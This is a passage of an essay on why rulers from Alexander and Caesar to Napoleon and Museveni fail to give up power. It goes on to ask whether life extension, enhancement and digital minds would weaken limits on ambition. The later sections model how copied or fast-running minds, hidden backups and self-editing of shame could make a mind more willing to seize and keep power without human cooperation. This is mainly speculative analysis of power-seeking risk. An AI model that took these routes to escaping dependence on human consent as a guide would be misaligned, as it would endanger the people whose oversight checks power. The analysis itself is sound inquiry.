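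Arrian or an earlier writer composed these speeches, so they are poor evidence of anyone's exact reasons. Sairam (2022), in a thesis on the Indian campaign, suggests that Alexander had decided to leave India some months earlier, when he was building a fleet on the river Hydaspes. If so, the refusal changed his plans less than Arrian's account implies. But he didn't give up conquest. On the way down to the ocean he attacked the Mallians, who would not submit, and nearly died of a wound after going over a city wall ahead of his men.

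Alexander spent his last months preparing to invade Arabia. His excuse was that the Arabs had sent him no ambassadors, but Arrian thinks Alexander was "insatiably ambitious of acquiring fresh territory". He was still giving orders for the voyage when he died of a fever at Babylon in 323 BC, aged 32. Arrian says that Alexander would never have been satisfied, even if he had added Europe to Asia and the British Isles to Europe.

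Diodorus, a Sicilian historian of the first century BC, describes still larger plans. The general Perdiccas found papers in which Alexander proposed building a thousand warships for a campaign against Carthage and the coasts of North Africa and Spain, and a road along the whole North African coast. The army voted to drop these plans as impractical. Perdiccas had wanted the army to reject them, so he had a reason to make them sound extravagant, and the historian W. W. Tarn, in *Alexander's ὑπομνήματα and the ‘World-Kingdom’*, calls the Carthage plan only "supposed". Arrian admits that he can't say what Alexander meant to do after Arabia.

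Alexander's plan to invade Arabia is much better attested, because Aristobulus saw the fleet. It is evidence of both appetite and a widening range of targets, since Alexander could hardly have attacked Arabia from the Persian Gulf before he conquered Persia. There is less evidence that he was afraid to stop, because he had inherited his throne and his soldiers were begging him to take them home.

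Arrian uses the same phrase, an ardent desire, for Alexander's wish to cross the Hyphasis and his wish to visit a desert oracle that Heracles was said to have consulted. At the Hyphasis, Alexander boasted of capturing a rock that Heracles had failed to take. So he partly wanted to outdo the heroes of legend, and more land could not settle that contest.

### Caesar

Julius Caesar is supposed to have said that Sulla "did not know his A. B. C." when he gave up the dictatorship. The remark comes from Suetonius's *The Life of Julius Caesar*, written about 150 years after Caesar's death. Suetonius took it from Titus Ampius. Caesar may have said it, but Ampius is not a reliable source because he was a vocal supporter of Caesar's enemy Pompey.

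Caesar's early aims were large but ordinary for a Roman noble. Suetonius describes him sighing in front of a statue of Alexander in Spain because he had done nothing memorable at an age when Alexander had already conquered the world. In 60 BC, Caesar gave up a triumph, the victory parade that Roman generals longed for, so that he could stand for the consulship. Suetonius also reports that Caesar, as a young politician, plotted with the rich senator Crassus to massacre senators and seize the state, but the sources Suetonius names were Caesar's opponents.

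Caesar's clearest chance to stop came at the end of 50 BC, after eight years of conquest in Gaul, when the Senate wanted him to give up his army. He offered to hand over most of his legions and keep one or two until he became consul again. Without an office he would have lost his immunity from prosecution, and his enemy Cato had sworn to put him on trial. The talks failed, and in January 49 BC he invaded Italy.

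Suetonius collects several explanations for why Caesar started the civil war. Pompey said that Caesar couldn't afford to finish the buildings and entertainments he had promised, and so wanted chaos. Others believed that he was afraid of a trial. According to Asinius Pollio, who was with him, Caesar looked at the enemy dead after his victory at Pharsalus and said that they had wanted this, and that he would have been condemned if he hadn't turned to his army. Still others thought that he had wanted to be a tyrant since his youth and now saw his chance.

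Pollio was an eyewitness, but Caesar was excusing himself, and some modern historians doubt that a trial was likely. The counter-offer is better evidence. A man who wanted only to rule Rome alone would hardly have offered to give up most of his army, unless he was sure that the Senate would refuse. So in 50 BC the danger of leaving his command probably mattered a great deal to Caesar.

It explains less of what happened after he won. His first dictatorship lasted eleven days. In 48 BC he took the office for about a year, in 46 BC for ten years, and early in 44 BC for life. Each term was longer than the last, which could mean that his idea of enough was rising, or that he was asking for as much as he could get at each stage.

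Caesar may have felt at one point that he had achieved enough. In a speech to the Senate in 46 BC, Cicero said Caesar had remarked that he had lived long enough for nature or for glory. Cicero told him he was wrong, because the republic still needed repair. But Caesar's last plans don't sound like those of a satisfied man. He intended to attack the Parthian empire, east of the Euphrates, and was about to join his army when senators murdered him on 15 March 44 BC.

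Plutarch wrote that Caesar competed with himself as if he were another person. Some decades later, Arrian wrote that if Alexander had found nobody else to strive with, "he would have striven with himself". The similarity suggests that this was a stock remark about conquerors, so it shouldn't count as independent evidence about either man.

Caesar couldn't have retired as safely as Sulla did. Sulla had killed his enemies, while Caesar pardoned many of his, including Brutus and Cassius, who went on to lead the plot against him. But taking the dictatorship for life was dangerous too, because ambitious senators in their forties could have waited out a ten-year term but not one that would end only when Caesar died.

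### Napoleon

Napoleon Bonaparte also extended his power in steps. He became First Consul of France for ten years after a coup in 1799, consul for life in 1802 and hereditary emperor in 1804. Marshal Marmont, who served him for years and deserted him in 1814, claims in his memoirs that Napoleon complained just after the coronation that he had been born too late. In Marmont's account, Napoleon said that the whole East had believed Alexander when he called himself the son of a god, but that the fishwives of Paris would laugh at Napoleon if he made the same claim.

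Napoleon's best chance to stop was probably in July 1807. He had beaten Austria, Prussia and Russia, and at Tilsit he made the Russian emperor his ally. Nobody on the continent could threaten him. Within a year his troops had occupied Portugal, and he had put his brother on the throne of Spain, until then his ally. His war with Britain explains part of this. He was trying to ruin British trade by closing every European port to it, so any country that let British goods in became a target. But he could have tried for peace with Britain, and the Spanish government already did much of what he asked.

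By the summer of 1813, Napoleon had lost an army in Russia and was fighting Russia and Prussia in Germany. On 26 June he met the Austrian foreign minister, Metternich, at Dresden. Austria wanted him to give up his Polish duchy, the provinces on the Adriatic and other conquests, and would join his enemies if he refused. If he had accepted, he would still have ruled far more territory than any French king. According to Metternich, Napoleon said that sovereigns born to their thrones could lose twenty battles and still go back to their capitals, but that he, a soldier who had risen from nothing, could not. He said his rule would end on the day he stopped being strong and therefore feared.

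Metternich is a self-serving source. There were no witnesses, he polished the story over many years, and it presents him as a calm statesman who had tried everything to keep the peace. But what Napoleon is supposed to have said was largely true. Francis of Austria had lost Vienna to him in 1805 and again in 1809, and had kept his throne both times. In October 1812 a general named Malet announced in Paris that Napoleon had died in Russia. He took over part of the city for several hours, and the officials he fooled didn't think to proclaim the emperor's infant son.

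An invented example shows how a ruler might need victories even if he wants only to survive. Suppose that without a recent victory he has a 15% chance of being overthrown each year. If he fights, he has a 25% chance of losing the war and his throne in the first year, but a win reduces the danger to 2% a year for the next three. His chance of lasting four years is

0.85⁴ ≈ 52% if he keeps the peace,

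0.75 × 0.98³ ≈ 71% if he fights.

So the upstart fights. A hereditary king who faces a 3% risk of losing his throne in each year of peace has an 89% chance of lasting four years without a war, so he should avoid one. But the upstart's victory wears off after four years, and he has to fight again. After three such wars he has only about a 35% chance of still being on the throne, even though war was the safer choice each time.

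In *Memoirs of Napoleon Bonaparte*, Napoleon's former secretary Louis de Bourrienne has him say much earlier that conquest had made him and only conquest could maintain him. The memoirs are unreliable, since they appeared after Napoleon's fall and other people wrote much of them. Napoleon's conduct fits the idea only in part. A ruler who needed victories to survive might have made peace in June 1813 on the strength of the two he had just won, at Lützen and Bautzen. Walter Scott's *Life of Napoleon Bonaparte* (1827) describes how these battles dazzled Napoleon's admirers, while Augereau, one of his marshals, was already saying that "our sun has set". Napoleon became more willing to compromise in August, which people attributed to his army's defeat at Vittoria in Spain. By then the truce was running out, and Austria joined the war against him.

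After Napoleon lost the battle of Leipzig in October, the allies made another offer. At Frankfurt in November, Metternich told a captured French diplomat that France could keep its "natural frontiers", the Rhine, the Alps and the Pyrenees. Napoleon's first reply proposed a peace conference but didn't accept the terms. His new foreign minister, Caulaincourt, accepted them on 2 December, but by then the allies were no longer offering them. Napoleon might not have been able to get this peace anyway. The offer was informal, the British government didn't want France to keep Belgium, and Metternich may have meant mainly to convince the French that their emperor was the obstacle to peace.

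In February 1814, with the allies marching on Paris, Napoleon gave Caulaincourt full authority to make peace. He took it back after winning several battles in a week. His demands had risen within a month, too quickly for the danger of being a defeated upstart to have changed. Either he now wanted more or he thought he could get more, and in both cases success made him harder to satisfy.

Napoleon abdicated in April 1814. The allies gave him the small Mediterranean island of Elba to rule and promised him a pension, which the new French government didn't pay. He also heard rumours that they would send him somewhere more remote. After ten months he sailed back to France and took power again, until his defeat at Waterloo ended his rule for good. Elba shows what can go wrong with a negotiated departure, but ambition may also have drawn him back, since he might have tried harder to get his pension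 if he had been content with the island.

### Museveni

Yoweri Museveni took power in Uganda in 1986 after leading a rebellion. He said then that Africa's problem was "leaders who want to overstay in power", as Grothe and Vaughan recall in their report on term limits. He has since said he meant leaders who stay without being elected.

Uganda's 1995 constitution allowed a president two five-year terms and barred anyone over 75 from standing. Museveni won elections in 1996 and 2001, and in 2001 he said he was seeking his last term. Parliament removed the term limit in 2005. In 2012 he told a television interviewer that he wouldn't lead the country after 75, because people have less vigour by then. Parliament removed the age limit in 2017, two years before he turned 75.

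In January 2026, at 81, Museveni won a seventh term. The Ugandan newspaper Red Pepper called it a landslide in *AU, World leaders hail M7 as he storms to 7th term* (2026). With about 94% of polling stations counted, he had 71.88% of the vote, according to Qaranimo's *Doorashooyinka Uganda oo soo dhamaaday* (2026). The main opposition candidate, Bobi Wine, rejected the result, and the government had cut off the internet before the vote, so the percentage is weak evidence of how many Ugandans wanted Museveni to stay.

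Museveni's best chance to leave came in 2006. He would have been 61, with twenty years in power and a good reputation abroad for rebuilding the country. Leaving would still have been a risk, because no Ugandan president had handed over to an elected successor and most had lost office to soldiers. The risk has probably grown since. His former doctor and long-time rival, Kizza Besigye, has been in prison since late 2024 and faces a treason charge, and a hostile successor could treat Museveni the same way. Museveni's son commands the army, which protects him while he is in office and may be meant to protect the family afterwards.

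Museveni prefers to say that his work isn't finished. At a rally in 2016 he asked how he could leave a banana plantation he had planted himself just when it was starting to bear fruit. Diocletian, by contrast, had used his cabbages as a reason to stay out of power. A plantation bears fruit every year, so Museveni's argument would justify staying in power indefinitely.

Museveni's opponents still speak as if he could choose to leave. In June 2026, Alice Alaso of the Alliance for National Transformation, a small party that had won 0.53% of the vote in January, said that he could still lead a peaceful transition (allAfrica, *Museveni Still Has Opportunity to Lead Peaceful Transition, Says Alaso*, 2026). In November he was still president, with a cabinet that dated from May (The Rio Times, *Uganda Politics Explained, Who Holds Power in 2026*, 2026).

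### Sorting the causes

The table gives a judgement of how well the evidence supports each cause.

| Cause | Alexander | Caesar | Napoleon | Museveni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appetite | strong, though Arrian is moralising | mostly from enemies | strong after 1807 | can't be separated from fear |
| More targets within reach | strong | some | strong | weak |
| Rising sense of "enough" | some | some | strong in 1814 | strong |
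| Rising danger in leaving | weak | strong in 50 BC | some | strong in recent years |
| Dependence on new victories | weak | weak | some, mostly in his own words | weak |

The row about a rising sense of "enough" has the weakest support. A ruler who has always wanted to rule for life has good reasons to hide it while he is weak, so Museveni's early promises may show only what he thought Ugandans wanted to hear. Napoleon in 1814 is better evidence because he changed his terms in private instructions to his minister, where he had little reason to pretend.

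Alexander and Napoleon are the best evidence that some rulers keep going out of ambition, because both could have stopped safely, Alexander when Darius made his offer and Napoleon after Tilsit. Both wanted more, which supports the view that great success doesn't satisfy such people. But it doesn't show that success made them greedier, since Alexander was already claiming all of Asia at 23 and Napoleon seized power at 30, at the first good opportunity.

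Giving up power mostly became dangerous later in these rulers' careers, and they helped to create the danger. Caesar feared a trial for what he had done as consul in 59 BC. Museveni has more to fear from a successor now than he did in 2006. This is the pattern in Basu's model, where a ruler who wants office only moderately ends up unable to leave it.

### Rulers who stopped at a border

Augustus, Caesar's great-nephew and heir, became the first Roman emperor and added more land to the empire than any Roman before him. He took Egypt, the rest of Spain, the Alps and the lands south of the Danube, and his armies reached the Elbe. In AD 9, German tribes destroyed three of his legions in the Teutoburg Forest. In a document read to the Senate after his death in AD 14, he listed the empire's soldiers and revenues and advised his successors to keep the empire within its existing borders.

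The historian Tacitus, writing about a century later, wasn't sure whether Augustus gave this advice out of fear or jealousy. If he was afraid, the defeat in Germany had taught him how dangerous expansion could be, but he may still have wanted more territory. If he was jealous, he didn't want a later emperor to outdo him, so the advice was itself a kind of ambition. Tiberius, who produced the document, didn't want new wars either, so he had a reason to emphasize the advice.

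Augustus, whose adoptive father Caesar had been assassinated, never gave up power. In 27 BC he announced that he was returning the state to the Senate and people, but he kept most of the army. Suetonius says that Augustus twice thought seriously of restoring the republic, and decided against it partly because he thought he wouldn't be safe as a private citizen.

Otto von Bismarck is a clearer case, because he stopped expanding while he was winning. As chief minister of Prussia, he fought three wars between 1864 and 1871 and united Germany under the Prussian king. After beating Austria in 1866, he talked the king out of marching into Vienna and taking Austrian land, because he expected to need Austria's friendship later. From 1871 he told the other powers that Germany was a satiated state. In 1887 he told the German parliament that Germany wanted nothing it could win by war, and credited the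 idea of satiated states to Metternich.

Germany acquired colonies in Africa and the Pacific in the 1880s, but Bismarck cared little for them and fought no more wars in Europe. His reasons were mostly practical. He thought another war of conquest would unite the rest of Europe against Germany. In this he looks like the agent with bounded utility that turns down a dangerous gamble when it already has a lot. He also did not need new victories to keep his job, because it depended on the king's trust.

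Bismarck's desire for office had no such limit. He had been in power for more than 25 years when Wilhelm II came to the throne in 1888, aged 29 and wanting to govern for himself. Bismarck tried to stay, and considered provoking a crisis with parliament that would make him indispensable. Wilhelm forced him to resign in March 1890, a few days before his 75th birthday. Bismarck spent much of his retirement attacking the new government through a Hamburg newspaper, and in 1896 he used it to reveal a secret treaty with Russia that his successors had let lapse.

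## Would the limits survive enhancement?

Alexander was still planning conquests when he died at 32, and Bismarck clung to office until the emperor dismissed him. Enhancement could postpone a ruler's death and make dismissal harder. It could also weaken the other two supposed limits on ambition, diminishing returns and the wish for esteem.

The answer depends largely on how far enhancement goes. A modestly enhanced person would be slightly cleverer than the cleverest people alive, or live a few decades longer, but would have ordinary feelings. A radically enhanced person might never age, or might run as software that thinks faster, copies itself and edits its own motives. Researchers can study how age and death affect rulers today, but claims about enhanced rulers rest on argument alone.

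### Does old age make rulers modest?

In *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*, Horowitz, McDermott and Stam (2005) examined more than 100,000 pairings of states between 1875 and 2002 and found that older leaders were generally more likely to start military disputes and to escalate them. If the shortness of life restrained ambition, we would expect rulers to want less as they got older, and perhaps to start fewer wars. In regimes built around one person, however, the risk of conflict did fall with the ruler's age, compared with other regimes.

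But voters who expect a war may prefer an older candidate, so the danger of war may bring old leaders to power, rather than old leaders making war more likely. Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager (2024), in *Leader age and international conflict*, avoided this problem by studying very close elections in democracies between candidates of very different ages. Chance largely decides who wins such an election, so the countries that narrowly chose the older candidate should otherwise resemble those that narrowly chose the younger one. The countries that chose the older candidate were much less likely to get into military conflicts. The difference was larger where the president's party also controlled the legislature, which gives a president more freedom to act.

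The better evidence that age calms leaders comes from close elections, so it covers only democracies. The evidence for dictators is weaker, but it also suggests that age has a calming effect. That effect isn't guaranteed, since Vladimir Putin ordered the full-scale invasion of Ukraine at 69.

Even if old rulers are calmer, it may not be because they have little time left. Bertoli and colleagues point out that aggression declines with age in people generally, particularly men, which may have more to do with the body. If rulers calm down because they have few years left, any treatment that lengthened their lives would undo the effect, but if the cause is an aging body, only a treatment that made them young again would.

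Starting wars is also an indirect measure of ambition. Staying in office is a more direct one, and age does little to stop rulers from doing that. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) studied 181 leaders of authoritarian regimes, excluding monarchies, who held power at some point between 1992 and 2019. Those who had ruled for at least 20 years and were at least 65 ruled for a median of 30 years in total. Death in office was the most common way for long-serving rulers to leave power. It accounted for 31% of exits among rulers with 20 years or more in power, 40% where the regime was also highly personal, and 50% where the ruler was at least 65 as well. Repression tended to increase towards the end of a long reign, most of all under rulers who went on to die in office.

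### Planning for after death

Some rulers try to extend their power beyond their own lives, which can endanger the power they already have. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz describe how Hosni Mubarak of Egypt meant his son Gamal to succeed him, a plan that many observers think turned part of the elite against him before the 2011 revolution. In Zimbabwe the army removed Robert Mugabe, at 93, when he seemed to be preparing his wife, Grace, to succeed him. Both men took risks for a future they could expect to see little of. The merchant who stops earning halfway through his remaining years would never take such risks, because a fortune is worth nothing to him once he is dead.

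China's First Emperor wanted both his life and his dynasty to last. According to the historian Sima Qian, who wrote about a century later under the dynasty that replaced the emperor's, he announced in 221 BC that his successors would be numbered Second Emperor, Third Emperor and so on for ten thousand generations. He sent expeditions to find a drug to keep him alive, and had hundreds of thousands of labourers working on his palace and tomb, near which farmers found his army of clay soldiers in 1974. He died in 210 BC, aged 49, and his dynasty fell within four years.

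Modern regimes usually survive a ruler's death better than that. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) reports that Frantz and Kendall-Taylor looked at all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012 and found the regime still in place a year later in 87% of cases. Even in highly personal dictatorships the figure is about 80%, according to an interview in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023). The heirs usually have good reason to keep the regime as it is.

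A ruler's death can still benefit their subjects. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that repression tends to ease in the five years after an authoritarian leader's rule ends, especially if the leader had ruled for 20 years or more in a highly personal regime. Long reigns also seem to make democracy less likely. It followed 48% of exits by leaders who had ruled for less than 20 years, but only 24% of exits by those who had ruled for longer. The prospect of death does little to moderate long-serving rulers, but death is what most often removes them from power.

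### Living to 150

On 3 September 2025, microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Putin and Xi Jinping, both 72, talking about living longer. Xi remarked on being 70 these days, and his interpreter quoted a Tang dynasty poem on the subject (AFP, *Open mic caught Xi, Putin discussing immortality*, 2025). Xi also said that, by the latest forecasts, some people born this century could live to 150 (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Stopping the clock*, 2025). Putin's interpreter spoke of repeated organ transplants that could let people "even achieve immortality" (The Moscow Times, *Putin and Xi Caught on Hot Mic Discussing Longevity and ‘Immortality’*, 2025). Putin later confirmed the conversation (Al Jazeera, *Putin and Xi caught on hot mic talking about living to 150*, 2025).

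Replacing organs probably wouldn't work, because ageing affects the whole body, as Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025) points out. Putin and Xi's exchange about immortality isn't evidence that they plan to rule for ever, since most people of 72 would like to live longer. But neither has to leave office soon. Russian law lets Putin stay until 2036, when he will be 83, and China abolished its limit of two presidential terms in 2018.

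A rough calculation shows that longer lives would keep rulers in power longer even if their ambitions stayed the same. Half of the long-serving personal rulers aged 65 or over die in office, so natural death removes about as many of them as everything else combined. Suppose a ruler has a 5% chance each year of dying naturally and a 5% chance of losing power some other way. On average he would last about ten more years, or about twenty if medicine removed the risk of natural death.

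The other risks might not stay the same, because a ruler who lives longer keeps his heir waiting longer. In the earlier example, a son with 50 years ahead of him and a father with 15 years left should try to seize the throne only if his chance of success is above 70%. Now give each of them another hundred years. If the son waits, he still gets only 35 years on the throne, but if he strikes now and wins, he gets 150, so he should strike if his chance of success is above 35/150, or about 23%.

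The son would also have more to lose, since failure would end a long and comfortable life as a prince. If each year as a prince is worth half as much to him as a year as king, he needs an 85% chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile with ordinary lifespans, and about 62% with the longer ones. So the extra caution only partly offsets the extra temptation. A ruler who understood this would have more reason to fear his family, and that fear may make him hold on to power more tightly.

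### Would an endless life use up its desires?

If the merchant never dies, there is no halfway point at which to stop earning. The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave another reason to think the merchant would stop wanting more. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), Williams argued that anyone who lived long enough would run out of things to live for. His example is Elena Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek and an opera by Leoš Janáček. An elixir has kept her at age 42 for 300 years, and she has become bored and indifferent to everything.

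Mitchell-Yellin, in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, explains that Williams's argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of desire. Conditional desires, such as those for decent meals and a roof over one's head, are for things people want if they are going to be alive, but they don't give people a reason to stay alive. Categorical desires, such as the desire to finish a book or to fight for justice, do. Williams thinks a person's categorical desires would eventually either stop motivating them, as Elena's did, or be replaced by new ones, in which case the person who enjoyed the later centuries would no longer really be the same person.

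This would be some comfort to the subjects of an ageless conqueror, because he would eventually get tired of conquest or turn into someone with other interests. But Elena took 300 years to get bored, and a bored ruler doesn't necessarily resign. Xenophon's Hiero got no pleasure from being a tyrant and still couldn't give up power.

Other philosophers doubt that boredom is inevitable. Some think that certain pleasures, such as sex, could attract people for ever, and others that whether people get bored depends on the person. A. G. Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's claim, that a few people with unusual psychology might enjoy an endless life, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. Someone could escape boredom with a desire that nothing can fully satisfy, such as the desire to improve oneself. The desire to outdo every other conqueror in history may work in the same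 way, so the rulers whose subjects most want them to lose interest could be the least likely to get bored.

Mitchell-Yellin's own reply is that people also have values, and that satisfying a value doesn't end it. Someone who wants a watch stops wanting it once it is on their wrist, but someone who values it still thinks it is good, worries about scratching it and has reasons to look after it.

Mitchell-Yellin also distinguishes wanting something to be protected from wanting to protect it oneself. The second desire gives a person a reason to stay around, and the job may never be finished. Mitchell-Yellin isn't writing about politics, but the distinction matters there. A president who wants the country to be safe can hand it to a competent successor, but one who wants to be the person keeping it safe can't. Museveni's remarks about leaving his banana plantation sound like the second desire.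 Mitchell-Yellin allows that someone with a perfect guarantee that the watch would always be safe might no longer need to guard it, but few rulers have that much confidence in a successor.

Mitchell-Yellin thinks the greatest danger to an immortal's sense of meaning is that the things they value will disappear as the world changes. An ordinary immortal could only watch this happen, but one who ruled a country could try to prevent it. If Mitchell-Yellin is right, an ageless ruler may stay interested in power for centuries and use it to keep the country as it was when they came to love it.

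### New things worth buying

Extra money matters little to a billionaire partly because there is little left to buy. Even modest enhancement could change that if it let people buy extra years of life. Most people in Bain and Bongiorno's survey chose $10 million or less for their ideal life, but they were thinking of the lives that money can buy now. If $100 million bought another 50 healthy years, more of them would probably want it.

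Radical enhancement could open up much more. Shulman and Bostrom describe possible digital minds that could get far more well-being out of resources than people can. Computer chips run millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a humanlike mind on fast enough hardware might think thousands or perhaps millions of times faster than a person. At a thousand times human speed, it would experience a thousand years in one calendar year. Running twice as fast would need roughly twice as much hardware, so each extra dollar would buy about as much extra life as the one before, until the mind got close to the limits of the technology.

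Shulman and Bostrom also point out that boredom and tolerance reduce the pleasure people get from repeating an experience, and that engineers could weaken both in a digital mind. They mostly discuss minds designed from scratch, but note that enhanced people and copied human brains could get some of these benefits too. If Williams is right and nobody edits out the boredom, a copied brain running at a thousand times human speed would take about 110 days to become as bored as Elena Makropulos.

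Power may have diminishing returns for a similar reason. A ruler has limited time and can give little attention to a fiftieth province. A mind that could copy itself could send a copy to govern each province, and so supervise, and perhaps enjoy, all of them.

In the bounded curve w/(w + k), new things worth buying make the scale k larger. The agent from the beginning, which had 99k and could gamble it all for 9,999k, refused unless its chance of winning was at least about 99%. If k becomes a hundred times larger, the same fortune brings the agent only about halfway to its ceiling instead of 99% of the way, and it will gamble whenever its chance of winning is above about 50%.

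Copying could have the same effect by making failure less serious. Suppose the agent keeps a hidden backup that, if the gamble fails, has a 99% chance of waking up with the old fortune intact. If the agent cares about the backup as much as itself, it risks very little and will again gamble at anything better than even odds.

| What changes | Odds needed to stake 99k on 9,999k |
|---|---|
| nothing | about 99% |
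| k becomes 10 times larger | about 91% |
| k becomes 100 times larger | about 50% |
| a backup survives failure 90% of the time | about 91% |
| a backup survives failure 99% of the time | about 50% |

This agent still has a ceiling, so its ambition is bounded in every row. But someone who trusts the agent for that reason needs to know where the ceiling is and what the agent would lose by failing, and radical enhancement could change both.

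Shulman and Bostrom propose a bargain that relies on ordinary people being easy to satisfy. If digital minds made the world astronomically rich and took 99.99% of the resources, people could live on the remaining 0.01% and find this at least 90% as good as having everything. On the bounded curve, that share is worth 0.9. If people were later enhanced and k grew a thousandfold, the same share would be worth less than 0.01, while everything would still be worth about 0.99. They would then have a strong reason to reopen the bargain.

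Shulman and Bostrom discuss how much a mind could benefit from resources, not how much it would try to get. A person can benefit from something without any urge to seize it. They also point out that engineers could instead build minds with wants that are trivial to satisfy, such as a wish that someone press a particular red button at least once. A human-derived mind, however, would start with human wants.

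### Would enhanced people care what others think?

People care what others think partly because they need others' help. Every ruler today depends on soldiers and officials who could refuse to obey. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz describe how protests bring down long-serving rulers when the security forces refuse to protect them or decide to remove them. A modestly enhanced ruler would have the same problem, because even a genius can't arrest a whole opposition alone. A radically enhanced one might use copies of himself as police, or machines that never refuse, and would then have no practical reason to care whether anybody approved of him.

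People also care about the opinions of those they don't need anything from. Byrnes's Approval Reward would explain this, and it could survive independence because it depends on whom a person admires, not on who is useful. But a radically enhanced person might admire only other enhanced people. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined a similar case, in which rational creatures were so much weaker than people that they could never resist or make anyone feel their resentment. He thought people ought to treat such creatures gently but wouldn't owe them justice, and that the creatures could own only what people let them keep. He added that many Europeans had been tempted to think they stood in this position over the native peoples of America, and had thrown off all restraints of justice and even of humanity.

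Hume's comparison is discouraging because Europeans and Native Americans had the same kind of mind. A difference in power, helped by Europeans' belief in their own superiority, was enough to make them abandon the restraints of justice. But people often feel compassion for animals that can't help or harm them. They care about elephants, though few would be ashamed if an elephant thought badly of them. An enhanced ruler might likewise stay kind to ordinary people without being ashamed to rule them.

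The desire for esteem could still restrain enhanced people if there were many of them and they judged one another by how they treated everyone else. A single enhanced person would have no peers to judge them.

### Editing one's own motives

Rulers already protect themselves from shame by surrounding themselves with flatterers. A mind that could edit itself could remove the shame directly. Someone who merely disliked the feeling might do so, but someone who wanted to be decent would have a reason to refuse, because they could foresee behaving worse without shame. Yudkowsky gives the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, since he didn't want people to die.

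Small edits are harder to refuse than large ones. Suppose a ruler finds his shame slightly too strong for his work and reduces it by a tenth. A year later he judges what remains by his new standard, finds it slightly too strong again and removes another tenth. After 20 such edits he has about 12% of the shame he started with. He approved each one, though at the start he would have refused to make the whole change at once.

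The same technology could make people safer. People who didn't trust themselves with power could reduce their envy and desire for status before taking it, or make themselves content with a fixed amount. This might go wrong, because social feelings may depend on one another, and someone who lost the capacity for envy might also lose some sympathy. A government that enhanced its agents could also make them loyal to itself, and then its ambitions would matter more than theirs.

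This is a danger, and perhaps an opportunity, for copied brains and for people whose brains engineers can alter in detail. None of it applies to a person who has only become somewhat cleverer or longer-lived.

### The case for modest enhancement

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares defend only modest enhancement. They want researchers who are one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann and better at noticing when they are fooling themselves. These researchers would have essentially the same brain structure and emotions as everyone else, and their minds wouldn't have to stay intact while growing millions of times larger. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore don't see aligning them with human values as a major problem.

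They do expect the usual problems of getting people to work together honestly, and say these matter much more in a group whose job is to create a superintelligence. They think such problems are manageable if the people are visibly altruistic from the start, their intelligence increases slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution with good incentives. Even then, they call it "entirely reasonable" to worry about a power grab. They claim this problem is much easier to solve than controlling machines with inhuman drives that nobody understands.

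The lives of very clever people give some support to the claim that cleverness doesn't bring a new appetite for power. Israel offered Einstein its presidency, a largely ceremonial office, in 1952, and he declined, saying that he lacked the aptitude and experience to deal properly with people. He is only one example, and von Neumann enjoyed his influence in Washington. But if high intelligence reliably produced tyrants, the pattern would be easy to see.

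Cleverness could still matter by improving a person's chances of success, because even someone with limited ambition will take more when the risk is small enough. The enhanced researchers' jobs would also put them closer to enormous power than Einstein was, so his modest behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do.

Their first condition is the hardest to check, because people who want power have a reason to look altruistic. Mnangagwa, for example, publicly promised to leave office in 2028. A history of giving up control would be better evidence than altruistic statements or even large donations, since founders can give away fortunes and still keep voting control of their companies.

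The second condition is more useful than it may look, because if intelligence increases slowly, nobody gets far ahead of everyone else, and colleagues have time to notice if someone changes.

The value of the third condition depends on how many people would have to cooperate to seize power. If each of 20 researchers independently has a 2% chance of being willing to do it, the chance that at least one is willing is about 33%, which is alarming if one person can succeed alone. If it takes three people acting together, the chance that enough are willing is only about 0.7%. Requiring several people to cooperate is a laboratory version of Madison's idea that power should check power.

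The calculation is too optimistic if the researchers influence one another or share a grievance. It fails completely for copied brains, because 20 copies of one researcher would probably make the same choice. The chance of a seizure of power would then be about 2% whether it required one copy or all 20. A group of different people, each modestly enhanced, can provide safeguards that copies can't.

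### The keys to the universe

Yudkowsky has also been willing to trust particular people with far more power. In 2018, in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he argued that an exact imitation of a human would be exactly as trustworthy as that human. He considered the AI researcher Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman reasonably aligned, and he was more or less content for someone to trust them with "the keys to the universe" because he expected them to give the keys back later.

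Some readers think this is obviously right, while others think it isn't cynical enough and cite the historian Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely.

Yudkowsky's remark avoids the common objection that people who seek high office are probably more ambitious than average, because somebody else would choose the holders of the keys for their character. He also expects them to hold the power only for a time. Among the leaders who left, the most common factor was that they had accepted an end point in advance.

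The evidence about anyone's character comes from a life in which other people could resist them. Cincinnatus shared power in Rome with other magistrates, and Mandela answered to a party and a constitution. Someone with total power would have no such limits, and would have to decide alone that the task was finished. They might also delay out of self-interest, because anyone who gives up the power becomes as vulnerable as everyone else to the next person who holds it, unless it can be divided or destroyed.

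How quickly power corrupts also matters, and so does the kind of mind that holds it. Suppose a trustworthy person in power has a one in a thousand chance, in each year of experience, of deciding to keep it permanently. After five years, the probability that the person will give it up is about 99.5%. A copy of the same person's brain running a thousand times faster would experience 5,000 years in that time, and the probability would fall to about 0.7%.

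The numbers are invented, and if a mind stayed honest for its first century, its chance of changing might fall rather than stay constant. But Yudkowsky's premise that an exact copy is as trustworthy as the original holds only at the moment of copying. After that, the copy's circumstances differ, and if it runs fast, it has much more time to change its mind. It would be safer to give power to a slow mind, and only for a short time.
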